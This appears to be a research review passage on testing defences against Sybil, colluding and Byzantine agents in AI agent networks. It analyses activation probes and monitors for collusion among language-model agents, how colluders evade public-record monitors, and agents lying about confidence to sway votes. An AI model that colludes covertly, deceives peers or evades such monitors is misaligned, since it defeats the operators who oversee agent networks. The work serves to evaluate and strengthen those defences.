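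Cao and colleagues report that almost all of the 50,000 accounts SybilRank ranked lowest were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. When Tuenti's staff inspected accounts that users had reported, only about 5% were fake. The 14 employees who inspected them deleted 800 to 1,500 fake accounts a day, so at that rate the roughly 180,000 fakes at the bottom of SybilRank's list would have taken them four to seven months to delete.

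Like SybilLimit, SybilRank relies on attack edges being scarce, and it has a similar bound. It succeeded on Tuenti because many of the Sybils there formed large clusters with few links to honest users. Some clusters had regular shapes such as stars and trees, which suggests that software had created the links. Cao and colleagues had expected this pattern from attackers who make accounts cheaply and in bulk. However, the accounts at the bottom of the list are the ones a graph method is good at finding, so checking them shows high precision but not what fraction of all Tuenti's Sybils the method caught.

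SybilRank did worse in a later test at Tuenti. Boshmaf and colleagues ran it on the network as it stood in February 2014, and staff inspected 100 random accounts from each block of 20,000 in the ranking. In the lowest block, 43% of the inspected accounts were fake, compared with 95% for Íntegro, Boshmaf and colleagues' own system. Íntegro predicts which honest users are likely to befriend a fake account, then gives their links less weight. Many of the fakes that SybilRank had placed higher up the list had more than 300 friends, compared with an average of 254 for all users. Attackers may have changed their methods since the first test, or Tuenti may have already removed the easy clusters, but the two tests are not enough to tell which.

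Simulation produced the same result once it included enough attack edges. Boshmaf and colleagues took a sample of real Facebook users, generated 3,068 fakes, and added attack edges one at a time until there were 35,306, or about 11.5 per fake. With few attack edges, both SybilRank and Íntegro ranked users well. As the number grew, SybilRank's AUC fell towards 0.7, while Íntegro's stayed above 0.92. SybilRank's performance also declined when they replayed a real infiltration by 65 automated accounts, adding the friendships in their original order.

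We don't yet know which pattern is more realistic for an agent network. If a link forms when one agent hires another, a Sybil that does cheap, adequate work gains an attack edge with every new honest customer, which would resemble Renren. If a link requires a deposit or a contract between owners, attack edges may be rare enough for clusters to form. A simulation can cover both cases, and show where the defence stops working, by varying the number of attack edges per Sybil from well below one to a hundred or more.

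### Sybils that do poor work

A mechanism can take into account how well agents work as well as how they connect. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes AgentRank-UC, which ranks the agents in a marketplace by usage and competence. It builds on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. In the usage ranking, each agent passes its rank on to the agents it hires, in proportion to how often it hires them. In the competence ranking, a call counts for more if it succeeds and the work is good, and for less if it is slow, expensive or risky. The final score is a weighted geometric mean of the two rankings.

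One of their experiments tested this against a clique of 5 to 10 Sybils that mostly called one another to look popular. The table gives the clique's final share of the total rank for three types of task.

| Ranking method | Clique's share of total rank |
|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% |
| Competence only | 8–9% |

Krishanamachari and Rajesh conclude that AgentRank-UC limits this kind of manipulation. In this experiment, though, ranking by competence alone limited it more, and adding usage restored some of the Sybils' advantage.

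The Sybils also performed worse than most other agents. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks, while the strongest all-round agents succeeded on about 80%. They took about 320 milliseconds per call, compared with 300 for typical agents, and their risk score was 0.10 instead of 0.05. The competence ranking penalises all three differences.

A simplified case shows how much this can matter. If only success counts, Krishanamachari and Rajesh's formula weights each call by −ln(1 − *s*), where *s* is the called agent's success rate. The weight is 0.69 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1.61 for one that succeeds 80% of the time. A buyer that calls each of these agents ten times passes 50% of its rank to the weaker one in the usage ranking, but only 30% in the competence ranking. If both agents succeed 80% of the time, each gets 50% in both rankings.

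The same holds for a whole market. If all agents work equally well, every call has the same weight, and the competence ranking is the same as the usage ranking. Combining them then changes nothing, so AgentRank-UC ranks a clique as high as counting calls would. (This ignores random variation and assumes that both rankings use the same settings.) AgentRank-UC can therefore resist a clique only to the extent that the clique's members do worse work than their competitors.

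There are reasons to make simulated Sybils less competent than honest agents. Krishanamachari and Rajesh wanted to know whether fake popularity could make incompetent agents prominent, so their Sybils had to be incompetent. The owner of an excellent agent also has less reason to cheat. But the owner of an ordinary agent has plenty of reason, and can run twenty copies that work as well as the original. Buyers who hire the copies may get decent work, but the clique still takes business from equally good competitors and can use its position to cheat later.

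### The missing run

The experiment needs a second run in which the Sybils' success rate, speed, cost and risk are drawn from the same distribution as those of the honest agents. Everything else would stay the same, including the size of the clique, how often its members call one another and the random numbers. A control run would use the same agents, but the Sybils would choose whom to call in the same way as honest agents. The difference in the clique's share of rank between these two runs is what it gained by colluding. If this gain is nearly as large under AgentRank-UC as under the usage ranking, the resistance in the original experiment came mainly from the Sybils' poor work.

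The clique size should also be a single number. In a market of 100 agents with equal shares of the rank, five Sybils would hold 5% and ten would hold 10%. A result of 11–12% is more than double the equal share for five Sybils but only slightly above it for ten.

The result also depends on how exclusively the Sybils call one another. The competence ranking divides each caller's rank among the agents it calls, so a Sybil that calls only Sybils passes rank only to them, however bad their work is. Suppose that 8 of 100 agents are such Sybils, that 8% of honest agents' calls go to them, and that agents pass on 85% of their rank at each step (a common PageRank setting). If the Sybils work as well as everyone else, Krishanamachari and Rajesh's formulas give them 37% of the total competence rank. If they succeed on 50% of tasks and all honest agents on 80%, they still get 24%, three times their share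 of the agents. The Sybils in the experiment preferred one another but did not call one another exclusively, so the attack could have done better at no extra cost.

### What the mechanism can see

Simulated mechanisms often have information that real ones would lack. Yang and colleagues' detector for Renren shows how much the right data can help. A simple version flagged an account if it sent more than 20 friend requests in a given period, other users accepted fewer than half of them, and few of the account's friends were friends with each other. On a test set of 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 normal users, this rule caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal users. But the rule requires a record of the requests that users declined, and only Renren had one. In an agent network with many operators, perhaps nobody can see all the offers that agents decline.

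A detector of this kind can also change how Sybils connect. If honest users accept one request in ten, a Sybil that sends them ten requests gains one attack edge, and fellow Sybils must accept eight more of its requests to bring its acceptance rate to 50%. Alvisi and colleagues argue that such detectors push Sybils back into the clusters that random walks can find. The effect is weaker at Renren's acceptance rate of 26%. A Sybil that sends 100 requests to honest users gains 26 attack edges, and 48 accepted requests to fellow Sybils are enough to pass. Testing the detector and the graph defence together would show whether Sybils then cluster enough for random walks to find them.

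Graph defences also need a few users known to be honest, and a simulation can supply these without error. Boshmaf and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker finds out who these users are. As fakes befriended more of the trusted users, both SybilRank and Íntegro became less accurate. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a detector for new fake accounts on Facebook and tests it with errors in the training labels, different shares of fakes and several ways for fakes to choose their targets. It reports an AUC above 0.9 for users who had sent only a few friend requests.

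The designer of a simulation must also choose what counts as a link. Zhong and Sastry (2017), in *Systems Applications of Social Networks*, distinguish links that users declare from links that a system infers from their activity. On social networks, far fewer pairs of users interact than are listed as friends. If a simulation treats every declared partnership between agents as a sign of trust, the mechanism may therefore receive a much denser network than if links were based on completed jobs. The denser network may also be easier for Sybils to enter.

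AgentRank-UC depends on reports from callers. In the simulation, the outcome of each call depended on the true abilities of the agent that did the work, and the description of the Sybil experiment mentions no false reports. A Sybil that hired another Sybil and got a bad result therefore apparently reported it as bad, whereas a real attacker would have it report a success. Krishanamachari and Rajesh list such inflated reports among the main threats. They propose that all callers sign their reports, that agents be able to confirm how many calls they received, and that the market audit 1–5% of the caller–agent pairs in each period. Signatures and confirmations don't help if one owner controls both sides of the call, so the market would have to rely on the audits. A run in which the Sybils lie would show how many audits it needs.

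## Simulating collusion

A collusion detector can look for signs of cooperation in how agents rate one another, what they write, or what happens inside their models. To test a detector, a researcher first has to produce colluders. There are four main ways to do this, and each makes colluders differ from honest agents in some way besides the collusion.

| How the researcher produces colluders | What else sets them apart |
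|---|---|
| A script fixes how they work and rate | The regularities of the script, such as top ratings in every round |
| An instruction in the prompt tells them to collude | The instruction, which is present whether or not they follow it |
| Agents get the same invitation and choose freely | What the joiners write afterwards, such as an agreement in private |
| Training puts the goal into the model's weights | Traces of the training examples, such as their tone |

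A detector that responds to something in the right-hand column can do very well in the simulation and still miss colluders that arose in another way.

### Scripted colluders in a ranking system

In the Fortytwo protocol, many AI agents answer the same question and then compare one another's answers in pairs. The protocol combines these comparisons into a ranking, selects the top answer and gives more influence to agents with a good record. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistic for catching agents that vote for each other. For agents *i* and *j*, it is the fraction of their shared rounds in which *i* ranked *j* in the top half. If *N* agents ranked at random, its expected value would be *N*/(2(*N* − 1)), which is close to 0.5 in a large network. The usual threshold is 1.2 times the expected value, or about 0.6. When the fraction exceeds the threshold, the protocol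 multiplies *j*'s weight by exp(−λ × excess), where the excess is the difference between the two and λ is typically 10 to 20.

Larin and colleagues consider colluders that produce poor answers with cheap models or random noise, rank each other high and rank everyone else low. The statistic detects such a pair by construction. Its value is 1, and with λ = 10 each colluder keeps exp(−4), or 1.8%, of its weight.

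Honest agents can also cross the threshold by chance. After 20 shared rounds, *i* exceeds 0.6 if it has ranked *j* in the top half at least 13 times. If *i* ranks at random, the chance of this is about 13%. After 200 rounds, *i* must have done so at least 121 times, and the chance is about 0.2%. A market of 100 honest agents has 9,900 ordered pairs, so about 1,300 of them would exceed the threshold after 20 rounds and about 20 after 200. If *i* has ranked *j* in the top half in 13 of 20 rounds, the pair is only 0.05 above the threshold, but *j* still loses 39% of its weight with λ = 10 and 63% with λ = 20.

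### Good agents look like colluders

Honest agents, however, try to rank answers by quality, not at random. Suppose *j* is an honest agent whose answers belong in the top half in 80% of rounds, and every other agent ranks them accordingly. The statistic then tends towards 0.8 for every *i*. The chance that it exceeds 0.6 is 97% after 20 rounds and almost 100% after 200, so collecting more data makes this kind of false alarm more likely. At 0.8, *j* keeps 14% of its weight with λ = 10 and 2% with λ = 20.

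The formula has no term for the quality of *j*'s answers. Larin and colleagues list a separate check that compares agents' rankings with known correct answers, but they do not connect it to this statistic. Requiring *i* and *j* to rank each other highly would not solve the problem, because two good agents would do that too.

A better baseline would be how often everyone else ranks *j* in the top half. Subtracting this from how often *i* does so gives about zero for the honest agent with good answers. It gives 0.8 for a scripted colluder whose poor answers reach the top half in only 20% of other agents' rankings, but only 0.2 for a colluder whose answers are as good as the honest agent's. A test of the corrected statistic should therefore include competent colluders.

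Larin and colleagues do not report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the statistic. They say that in their simulations an attacker with more than one identity could not profit once λ exceeded 10, if the entry tests cost far more than running the agents. But their formula for the attacker's revenue leaves out the threshold. At λ = 10, two colluders that always rank each other high keep exp(−10), or 0.005%, of their revenue under this formula, about 400 times less than with the threshold. Two honest agents that ranked at random would keep only exp(−5), or 0.7%. The attacker's losses therefore follow largely from the formula, and would be smaller under the protocol's intended rule.

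### Colluders that follow an instruction

Researchers usually simulate collusion between language-model agents by putting an instruction to collude in the prompt. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a benchmark called NARCBench, in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. In the collusion runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning.

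The detector uses a probe, a simple classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe scores each agent, and the detector combines the scores into one for the whole committee. On the 50 main scenarios, the best way of combining the scores reached an AUC of 1.00 with each of four models. On six other kinds of task, including code review and stock recommendations, the best method caught 38% of collusion runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 38% figure is uncertain because there were at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would have meant a rate of almost 3%.

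Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, describe a related detector called AcMAS. It flags an agent whose activations differ too much from the average of normal agents. Against agents compromised by, for example, malicious prompts, it reached an F1 score of 0.93 to 0.94. (F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number, with 1 as the maximum.)

Both detectors could have achieved these results by recognising hostile text in an agent's input, whatever the agent then decided to do. As precautions, Rose and colleagues varied the style of the instructions, tested the probe on fields that it had not seen in training, and showed that a probe trained on two random groups of honest agents found no difference between them. These checks do not show whether the detectors responded to the instruction itself or to the agent acting on it. Agents that received the instruction but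 refused it could have helped to show this, but when the researchers checked 36 collusion runs on the other tasks, they discarded the four in which an agent had refused.

Researchers still usually test collusion detectors on agents instructed to collude. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) used NARCBench to evaluate a detector that needs no labelled examples of collusion. The detector kept 85% of the earlier probes' advantage over guessing.

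### Agents that received the instruction and refused

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, kept NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios and added honest agents that resemble colluders. A committee of three to eight agents discusses a case for four rounds and then votes between a fair option and a target the colluders want. In a second task, a review board decides whether to accept a flawed software change. The paper reports a benchmark of 2,500 committee and 1,476 code-review episodes, although its main committee comparison alone uses 2,900. Of these, 1,000 are collusion attempts and the other 1,900 fall into five groups.

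| Group | What some or all members receive | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary committees | Nothing extra | 700 |
| Honest coordinators | An instruction with an honest motive, and a private channel | 600 |
| Refusers | The collusion instruction, plus a note that they have decided not to take part | 300 |
| Open advocates | A preference for the target that they may disclose | 150 |
| Committees under cost pressure | A public message from the chair that favours the target | 150 |

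An earlier version of the benchmark lacked these lookalike groups, and a probe reached an AUC of 1.00 on it. But the probe scored failed attempts as high as successful ones and flagged every "colluder" that had nobody to collude with, which suggested that it was detecting something other than collusion.

On the new episodes, a probe trained as in NARCBench did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, whose code was not public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of agents in ordinary committees. Even a classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUC of 0.883, but its AUC for colluders against refusers was 0.542.

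To remedy this, Mohsin and Rahman added the lookalike groups to the training data as examples of honest behaviour. The resulting probe caught 86% of attempts before the vote, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUC of 1.00. However, it could have distinguished them by recognising the refusal note. They therefore removed the instruction, the note and the private discussion from the context and recomputed the activations for the same public messages. The AUC fell to 0.61.

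The fall was smaller in three further experiments, to 0.746 on code review, 0.774 with a larger model and 0.797 with a model from another company. Only the code review result was below the 0.75 cut-off that Mohsin and Rahman had set in advance for a successful replication. Removing text also makes the probe's inputs unlike its training data, which may explain part of the fall.

Two other results suggest that the probe responds mainly to the instruction. It flagged 59% of the episodes in which agents received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 90% when they did act. A version that ran during the discussion usually flagged the episode in the same round that the instruction arrived.

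A probe that detects instructions is still useful. If an attacker has slipped a hostile instruction into an agent's input, the probe could reveal it even when the network's operator can't see it. But an alarm from the probe would not prove that the agent colluded.

### The vote gives the answer away

Mohsin and Rahman call an attempt successful if every colluder votes for the target. After the vote, a rule that flags any committee with a vote for the target therefore finds every success by definition, and its AUC was 0.990. Before the vote, the rule detected nothing because there were no votes yet. The language models that judged the discussions also depended on the outcome. Their AUC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

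The leak is smaller when honest groups sometimes reach the same outcome. In code review, honest boards also approved some of the flawed changes, and the vote rule caught only 15% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate, although its AUC was still 0.98.

Counting only successful attempts can also make a detector look better than it is. Only 412 of the 1,000 committee attempts succeeded. A detector that caught 98% of those and none of the 588 failed attempts would catch only 40% of all attempts. An operator would want to know about the failed attempts too, since the same agents may try again.

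Researchers know which language-model agents received the instruction, but they have to judge from the agents' behaviour which ones followed it. In 15.4% of collusion episodes, an automatic check found no sign that the agents had acted on the instruction. In 23.8% of refusal episodes, it found agents siding with the target, mostly in private. Nobody checked these cases by hand, so some of the labels may be wrong.

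### How much the public discussion reveals

In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. In those attempts, a monitor that reads only the public discussion has little evidence of collusion, and a probe may outperform it simply because the activations also reflect the private instruction.

To measure this limit, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported. On a sample of 60 messages, its labels matched the majority view of three people 97% of the time. They then trained a classifier on every agent's public position in every round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 5% of committee attempts and 36% of code-review attempts, while the probe caught 86% and 87%. When no colluder had argued for the target in public, the classifier caught none of the committee attempts and the probe caught 77%.

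The classifier is an upper bound only for monitors that use stated positions. Mohsin and Rahman treat it as one for all monitors that read the public record. One of their language-model judges, which read the full public discussion, caught 25% of committee attempts, perhaps by using tone or phrasing. The gap to the probe remains large, and much of it comes from the different information available to each detector.

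### Free choices and trained-in goals

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations also reflect the decision to collude by giving agents the collusion instruction and telling them that the choice was theirs. In 900 episodes, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Both groups received the instruction, so a probe trained on the clearest joiners and the refusers could not use it to tell them apart. The probe separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUC of 0.98. On the earlier test, which compared instructed colluders with refusers after removing the instruction, its AUC was 0.73, while the other probe's was 0.61. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the decision itself.

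That information is not yet enough for a reliable alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the new probe caught 19% of committee attempts. Adding more kinds of honest agents to its training data raised this to 45%, while adding more joiners did not help. Honest coordinators caused the worst false alarms, so the probe may respond partly to any private agreement.

In another experiment, the prompts did not mention collusion. Mohsin and Rahman trained one copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed, and another on honest coordinators' replies. In a pilot, the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time and the second never did. The probe trained on instructed colluders and lookalikes distinguished the two copies with an AUC of 0.995, and with an AUC of 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. This shows that the probe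 can respond to more than an instruction in the prompt.

Despite its high AUC, the probe was not a usable alarm. With the threshold from the earlier experiments, it flagged every run with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of runs with the honestly trained copy and 28% with the original model. The probe trained on free choices had no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the trained-in goal. It is also unclear why the probe could separate these runs from the others. Colluders' replies may differ in tone from honest coordinators' replies, and training could have left a trace of that tone in the weights. Training a third copy on honest replies rewritten in the colluders' tone could help test this.

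### Collusion without an instruction

Agents sometimes appear to collude without being told to. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing agents that are supposed to cooperate, calls this "unprompted collusion". It examines conversation logs together with regret, which measures how far an outcome falls short of the best available one. Measuring the outcome helps because no instruction identifies the colluding agents.

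Two tests suggest that detectors trained on instructed colluders transfer poorly to such cases. Both build on a setup by Shi and co-authors in which agents review each other's work. Rose and colleagues ran a version in which a fault prevented two agents from sending each other enough material to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent counted as colluding, typically by approving work that it could not verify. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73, depending on how the detector combined the scores. Using a language model to search the 229 cases, they found only two in which the agents put the collusion into words, and they note that the other cases may have been poor judgement.

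Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing on episodes that Shi and co-authors had published. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.89, because these agents discussed the collusion openly. Whether a text monitor or a probe looks better can therefore depend on how the agents came to collude.

### Controls for a rating-based detector

The same controls apply to a detector that uses only ratings. In the market of 100 agents, suppose that 20 sellers form a cartel and the other 80 are honest. A test could include the following:

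- **Lookalike honest groups.** Some honest sellers should earn top ratings from everyone through good work, some should hire each other often because their skills fit together, and some should receive the cartel's invitation and decline. The false-alarm rate for each group matters as well as the average. If the detector flags four of five excellent sellers and nobody else, the overall rate is only 5%, but it is 80% for the excellent sellers.
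- **Scoring before the outcome.** If the cartel succeeds when a member reaches the top ten, the detector should use only data from before that happens.
- **All attempts.** The detection rate should include cartels that exchanged favourable ratings without improving anyone's position.
- **A trivial baseline.** A classifier that sees only the number of jobs, the number of ratings and the age of each account should do much worse than the detector. If it does not, the simulation has probably made the colluders too easy to recognise.
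- **A second source of colluders.** The researcher can set the threshold on scripted colluders and then test it, unchanged, on agents that chose to join. The honest agents should also differ between the two tests, since a new setting can raise the false-alarm rate even when the detector still ranks colluders above honest agents.

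## Simulating Byzantine agents

A Byzantine agent may do anything, but a simulated one does only what the researcher programs or prompts it to do. The fault model sets out what faulty agents may do and what the network still guarantees, such as delivery of every message. Two recent studies of language-model agents seem to conflict, mainly because they use different fault models and measures of success. One reports reliable answers with six of seven agents Byzantine. In the other, agents often failed to agree on a number even though all were honest.

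### What a fault model has to fix

For an agent network, a fault model has to specify:

- whether a faulty agent may send different messages to different peers, which computer scientists call equivocation
- whether it may send messages in another agent's name
- whether it may stay silent, towards everyone or only towards some peers
- whether faulty agents coordinate
- whether the attacker chooses their positions, such as a hub that all messages pass through
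- whether messages arrive in step, and whether faulty agents can read a round's honest messages before they send their own

The timing of the attackers' moves can by itself change a simulation's result. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol in which a committee of agents either certifies a verdict on a claim or aborts. The committee certified a verdict in 72% of tasks when the attackers submitted their views without seeing the honest agents' views, and in 64% when they read those views first.

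The fault model also determines how many faulty agents a protocol can withstand. The one-third bound applies to messages without signatures, but signatures do not always let a group withstand any number of faulty agents. Suppose that each agent starts with an opinion, and that the honest agents must keep theirs whenever they all agree. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) proves that honest agents must then outnumber faulty ones, even with signatures. If 50 of 100 agents want to expel a seller and 50 want to keep it, either half could be the faulty one, so no rule can guarantee that the group adopts the honest half's opinion.

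Some protocols for language-model agents assume much milder faults. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) guarantees results only if a failed agent stops responding and otherwise follows the protocol exactly, so its guarantees don't cover an agent that lies.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also treats a model's errors as crashes, and concludes that tolerating *f* faulty agents takes only 2*f* + 1 agents instead of 3*f* + 1. But a mistaken agent casts a wrong vote, while a crashed one doesn't vote at all. Majority voting works with 2*f* + 1 agents if at most *f* are wrong, the rest all give the same right answer, and a trusted program counts the votes. Under those conditions it works even if the faulty agents lie, so fewer agents are needed because the counter is trusted, not because errors are like crashes. The assumption that at most *f* agents are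 wrong is harder to defend when the agents run on similar models and make the same mistakes.

### Agreement, a valid value and a correct answer

Papers on Byzantine agents often use "consensus" for any of three goals. Agreement means that all honest agents decide on the same value. Validity restricts what that value may be. Correctness means that the value matches an answer that exists independently of the agents, such as the solution to an equation.

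*Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (Georgiou, Piduguralla and Peri, 2025) distinguishes two versions of validity: common-value consensus, where honest agents that all propose the same value must decide on it, and strong consensus, where the decision must always be a value that some honest agent proposed. The two differ when honest agents propose different values. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) describes a method for agreeing on a number one binary digit at a time. If some honest agents propose a price of 1 (01 in binary) and the others propose 2 (10), they could settle on 3 (11), which none of them proposed. Common-value consensus allows this result, but strong consensus does not.

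Even strong consensus can produce a verdict that most honest agents voted against. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found an example in their own protocol. If eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient" and two Byzantine agents vote "support", the vote is tied at five each, and the protocol's published tie-break rule favours "support". This result satisfies strong consensus, because all honest agents accept it and three of them had proposed it, but the two attackers have overturned the honest majority. Xu, Ounis and colleagues fixed this by requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote. With this change, the share of tasks in which the committee certified a verdict fell by 2 percentage points when attackers submitted without reading the honest views.

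Even without attackers, agents can also agree on a wrong answer or fail to agree on a right one. In Gao (2026), *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, six agents running on GPT-5.6 or Claude 5.5 models had to work out how many staff to schedule in three roles. Each agent held some of the facts, which included one contract described twice and another that had been cancelled. Gao counted an answer as accurate if it was within one worker of the right number in every role. In 72 of the 240 runs in which agents explained their proposals, the median proposal was accurate but the agents disagreed. When they shared only numbers, they agreed on an inaccurate answer in 37 of 240 runs.

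*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the same gap in approval systems. Agents that check a proposed change can all follow the voting protocol, sign their votes correctly and still approve a change that breaks a security rule. A simulation that measures only whether the honest agents agree would count this as a success.

### Six Byzantine agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks of seven language-model agents stayed reliable when six of the agents were Byzantine. However, the Byzantine agents were not told to lie or disrupt. They received the same prompt as the honest agent but ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-4o-mini. For each task, the researchers used ten questions they chose because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly.

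In a first experiment, the agents solved ten school mathematics problems and revised their answers after seeing those of their neighbours. With all seven agents connected to one another, the group got nine problems right. But 44 of the 70 initial answers were already correct. The one honest agent gave at most ten of these, so the six "Byzantine" agents gave at least 34 correct answers out of 60, or 57%.

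Zheng and colleagues compare these groups with groups of "traditional" agents, whose responses they supplied directly. The traditional groups failed once more than two or three of the seven agents were malicious. Part of the difference may be that the weaker language models were often right and could correct themselves, which an agent with a fixed wrong answer can't do.

The researchers then designed a voting rule based on confidence. Each agent first adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. The system then selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

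Suppose that seven connected agents answer a question whose correct answer is 12. The table shows two cases.

| | One correct agent | One confident wrong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that answer 12 | 1, with confidence 0.95 | 6, with confidence 0.90 |
| Agents that answer 15 | 6, with confidence 0.70 | 1, with confidence 1.00 |
| Majority vote selects | 15 | 12 |
| Confidence rule selects | 12 | 15 |

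In the first case, six agents see a more confident neighbour and switch to the correct answer. In the second, six correct agents switch to the wrong answer for the same reason. The rule can therefore withstand six mistaken agents that report their doubts honestly, but one agent that lies about its confidence can defeat it. A majority vote with a trusted counter would withstand up to three liars if the other four agents were right.

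When agents stated their confidence in words, results varied widely by task. A fully connected group of seven agents, six of them weaker models, correctly answered nine of ten mathematics problems, five of ten common-sense questions, and three of ten questions that sounded dangerous but were harmless.

### Reading confidence from inside the models

A second version of the rule measured confidence from the models' activations and was right on all ten questions in every task and every arrangement of the network. It requires much more access, because someone has to read the activations of all seven agents, including the hostile ones, and train a classifier for each model on answers already marked as right or wrong. An operator that runs every agent can do this, but in a market of agents with different owners, an attacker could refuse to supply its activations or send those of another model.

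The questions also made this test easier. Before the agents exchanged answers, accuracy was exactly one in seven for every task and arrangement, as it would be if the honest agent were right on every question and the other six were always wrong. For common sense, Zheng and colleagues list questions that the honest agent's model answered correctly and the faulty agents' model did not. A classifier that only recognised which model had written an answer would have scored perfectly.

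On all three tasks, the accuracy of individual agents after the exchange was 100% when every agent was connected to every other, 43% (three of seven agents) in a chain, and 29% (two of seven) in a star with a faulty agent at the hub. We would expect these figures if only the honest agent's direct neighbours adopted its answer, since an agent inside a chain has two neighbours and an agent at the edge of a star has one. The system's final answer was still correct in the star because the confidence rule does not depend on how many agents support an answer.

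Ten correct answers out of ten are also weak evidence of perfect reliability. By the formula for zero failures, the error rate could be as high as 26%, even on new questions picked the same way.

### The same rule against agents that lie

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the confidence rule with hostile agents that gave a weak model's answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. In one experiment, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and three hostile agents worked on HMMT-25, a set of competition math problems. The honest agents initially solved every problem. After the agents exchanged answers under the confidence rule, a majority of the honest agents had the right answer on only 10% of the problems.

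In other tests, fewer liars were enough to disrupt the group. Lee and colleagues ran a fully connected group of seven agents, with four GPT-5 agents, two honest agents on a weaker model and one liar. On common-sense questions, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17%. A classical protocol is meant to tolerate any share of liars below one-third, so the confidence rule did worse than that standard with only one liar in seven, although Zheng and colleagues had presented it as exceeding the classical limit.

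### Honest agents that could not agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies a game with no correct answer. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, all agents propose a number with a short justification, see the other proposals, and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counts as valid consensus if the agents vote to stop within the 50 rounds and all honest agents hold the same number, which must be one that an honest agent started with.

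Only 41.6% of 600 runs without a Byzantine agent reached valid consensus. The rate was 46.6% with four agents and 33.3% with sixteen. All agents ran on one of two small Qwen3 models. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the 8-billion-parameter model in 15.8%. The overall figure is the average of these two, so it depends heavily on the choice of models. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt had no mention of Byzantine agents, but in 59.1% when the prompt included a warning that some might be present.

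More capable models may agree much more often. In an easier staffing task by Gao, four agents each held one fact and explained their proposals, and 223 of 240 runs ended with proposals within one worker of each other. But that task has a right answer to converge on, and Berdoz and colleagues required identical numbers.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Success fell further, mostly because the games ran out of time. The honest agents rarely stopped on different numbers or on a number none of them had started with.

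The rules of the game help explain why stalling was so common. If the Byzantine agents never vote to stop, the votes must come from the eight honest agents. Six votes are enough when there is one Byzantine agent, but seven are needed when there are two, and all eight when there are three or four. With three or four Byzantine agents, a run therefore counts as a failure if seven honest agents have agreed and noticed it but the eighth keeps voting to continue.

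The attackers' instructions also encouraged stalling. The attackers' goal was to keep the honest agents from holding the same number, and they won if time ran out. The prompt described voting to continue as usually the best choice. The attackers had no reason to steer everyone towards a particular wrong number, so the rarity of corrupted results does not show that the group would resist such an attack.

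Berdoz and colleagues note that they tested only one Byzantine strategy and two sizes of one model. They also note that a Byzantine agent had to send the same message to everyone and could not forge an identity or block other agents' messages. The results therefore show that small prompted models can fail even against limited attackers, but not how often other models would fail or how much damage a less restricted attacker could do.

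### Why neither study overturns the one-third bound

The two studies differ on almost every point that a fault model and a goal have to settle.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Berdoz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A correct answer | Agreement on an honest agent's starting number |
| Faulty agents | Weaker models that try to answer correctly | Models with instructions to prevent agreement |
| Evidence besides messages | The question, which each agent can try to solve | None |
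| How the group decides | A formula compares confidence | The agents choose numbers and vote to stop |

The one-third bound concerns what a protocol can guarantee against the worst possible behaviour, which Zheng and colleagues did not test. Their experiment with six of seven agents faulty also could not test agreement between honest agents, because there was only one. The group got the right answer because that agent could solve the questions and the formula favoured its answer.

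The failures Berdoz and colleagues observed do not contradict the bound either, because the bound does not guarantee that agents will find a working protocol by talking. When every agent is honest, they can always agree by following a simple protocol in which they all adopt the lowest number from the first round and vote to stop. The 41.6% measures how well the models coordinate without such a rule.

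Their fault model also removes the difficulty behind the bound. The impossibility proof works because an honest agent cannot tell whether a commander sent conflicting orders or another agent misreported them. If every agent must send the same message to everyone, all honest agents see the same list of numbers. They can then reach agreement by applying any fixed rule, such as taking the median of the first round, no matter how many attackers there are.

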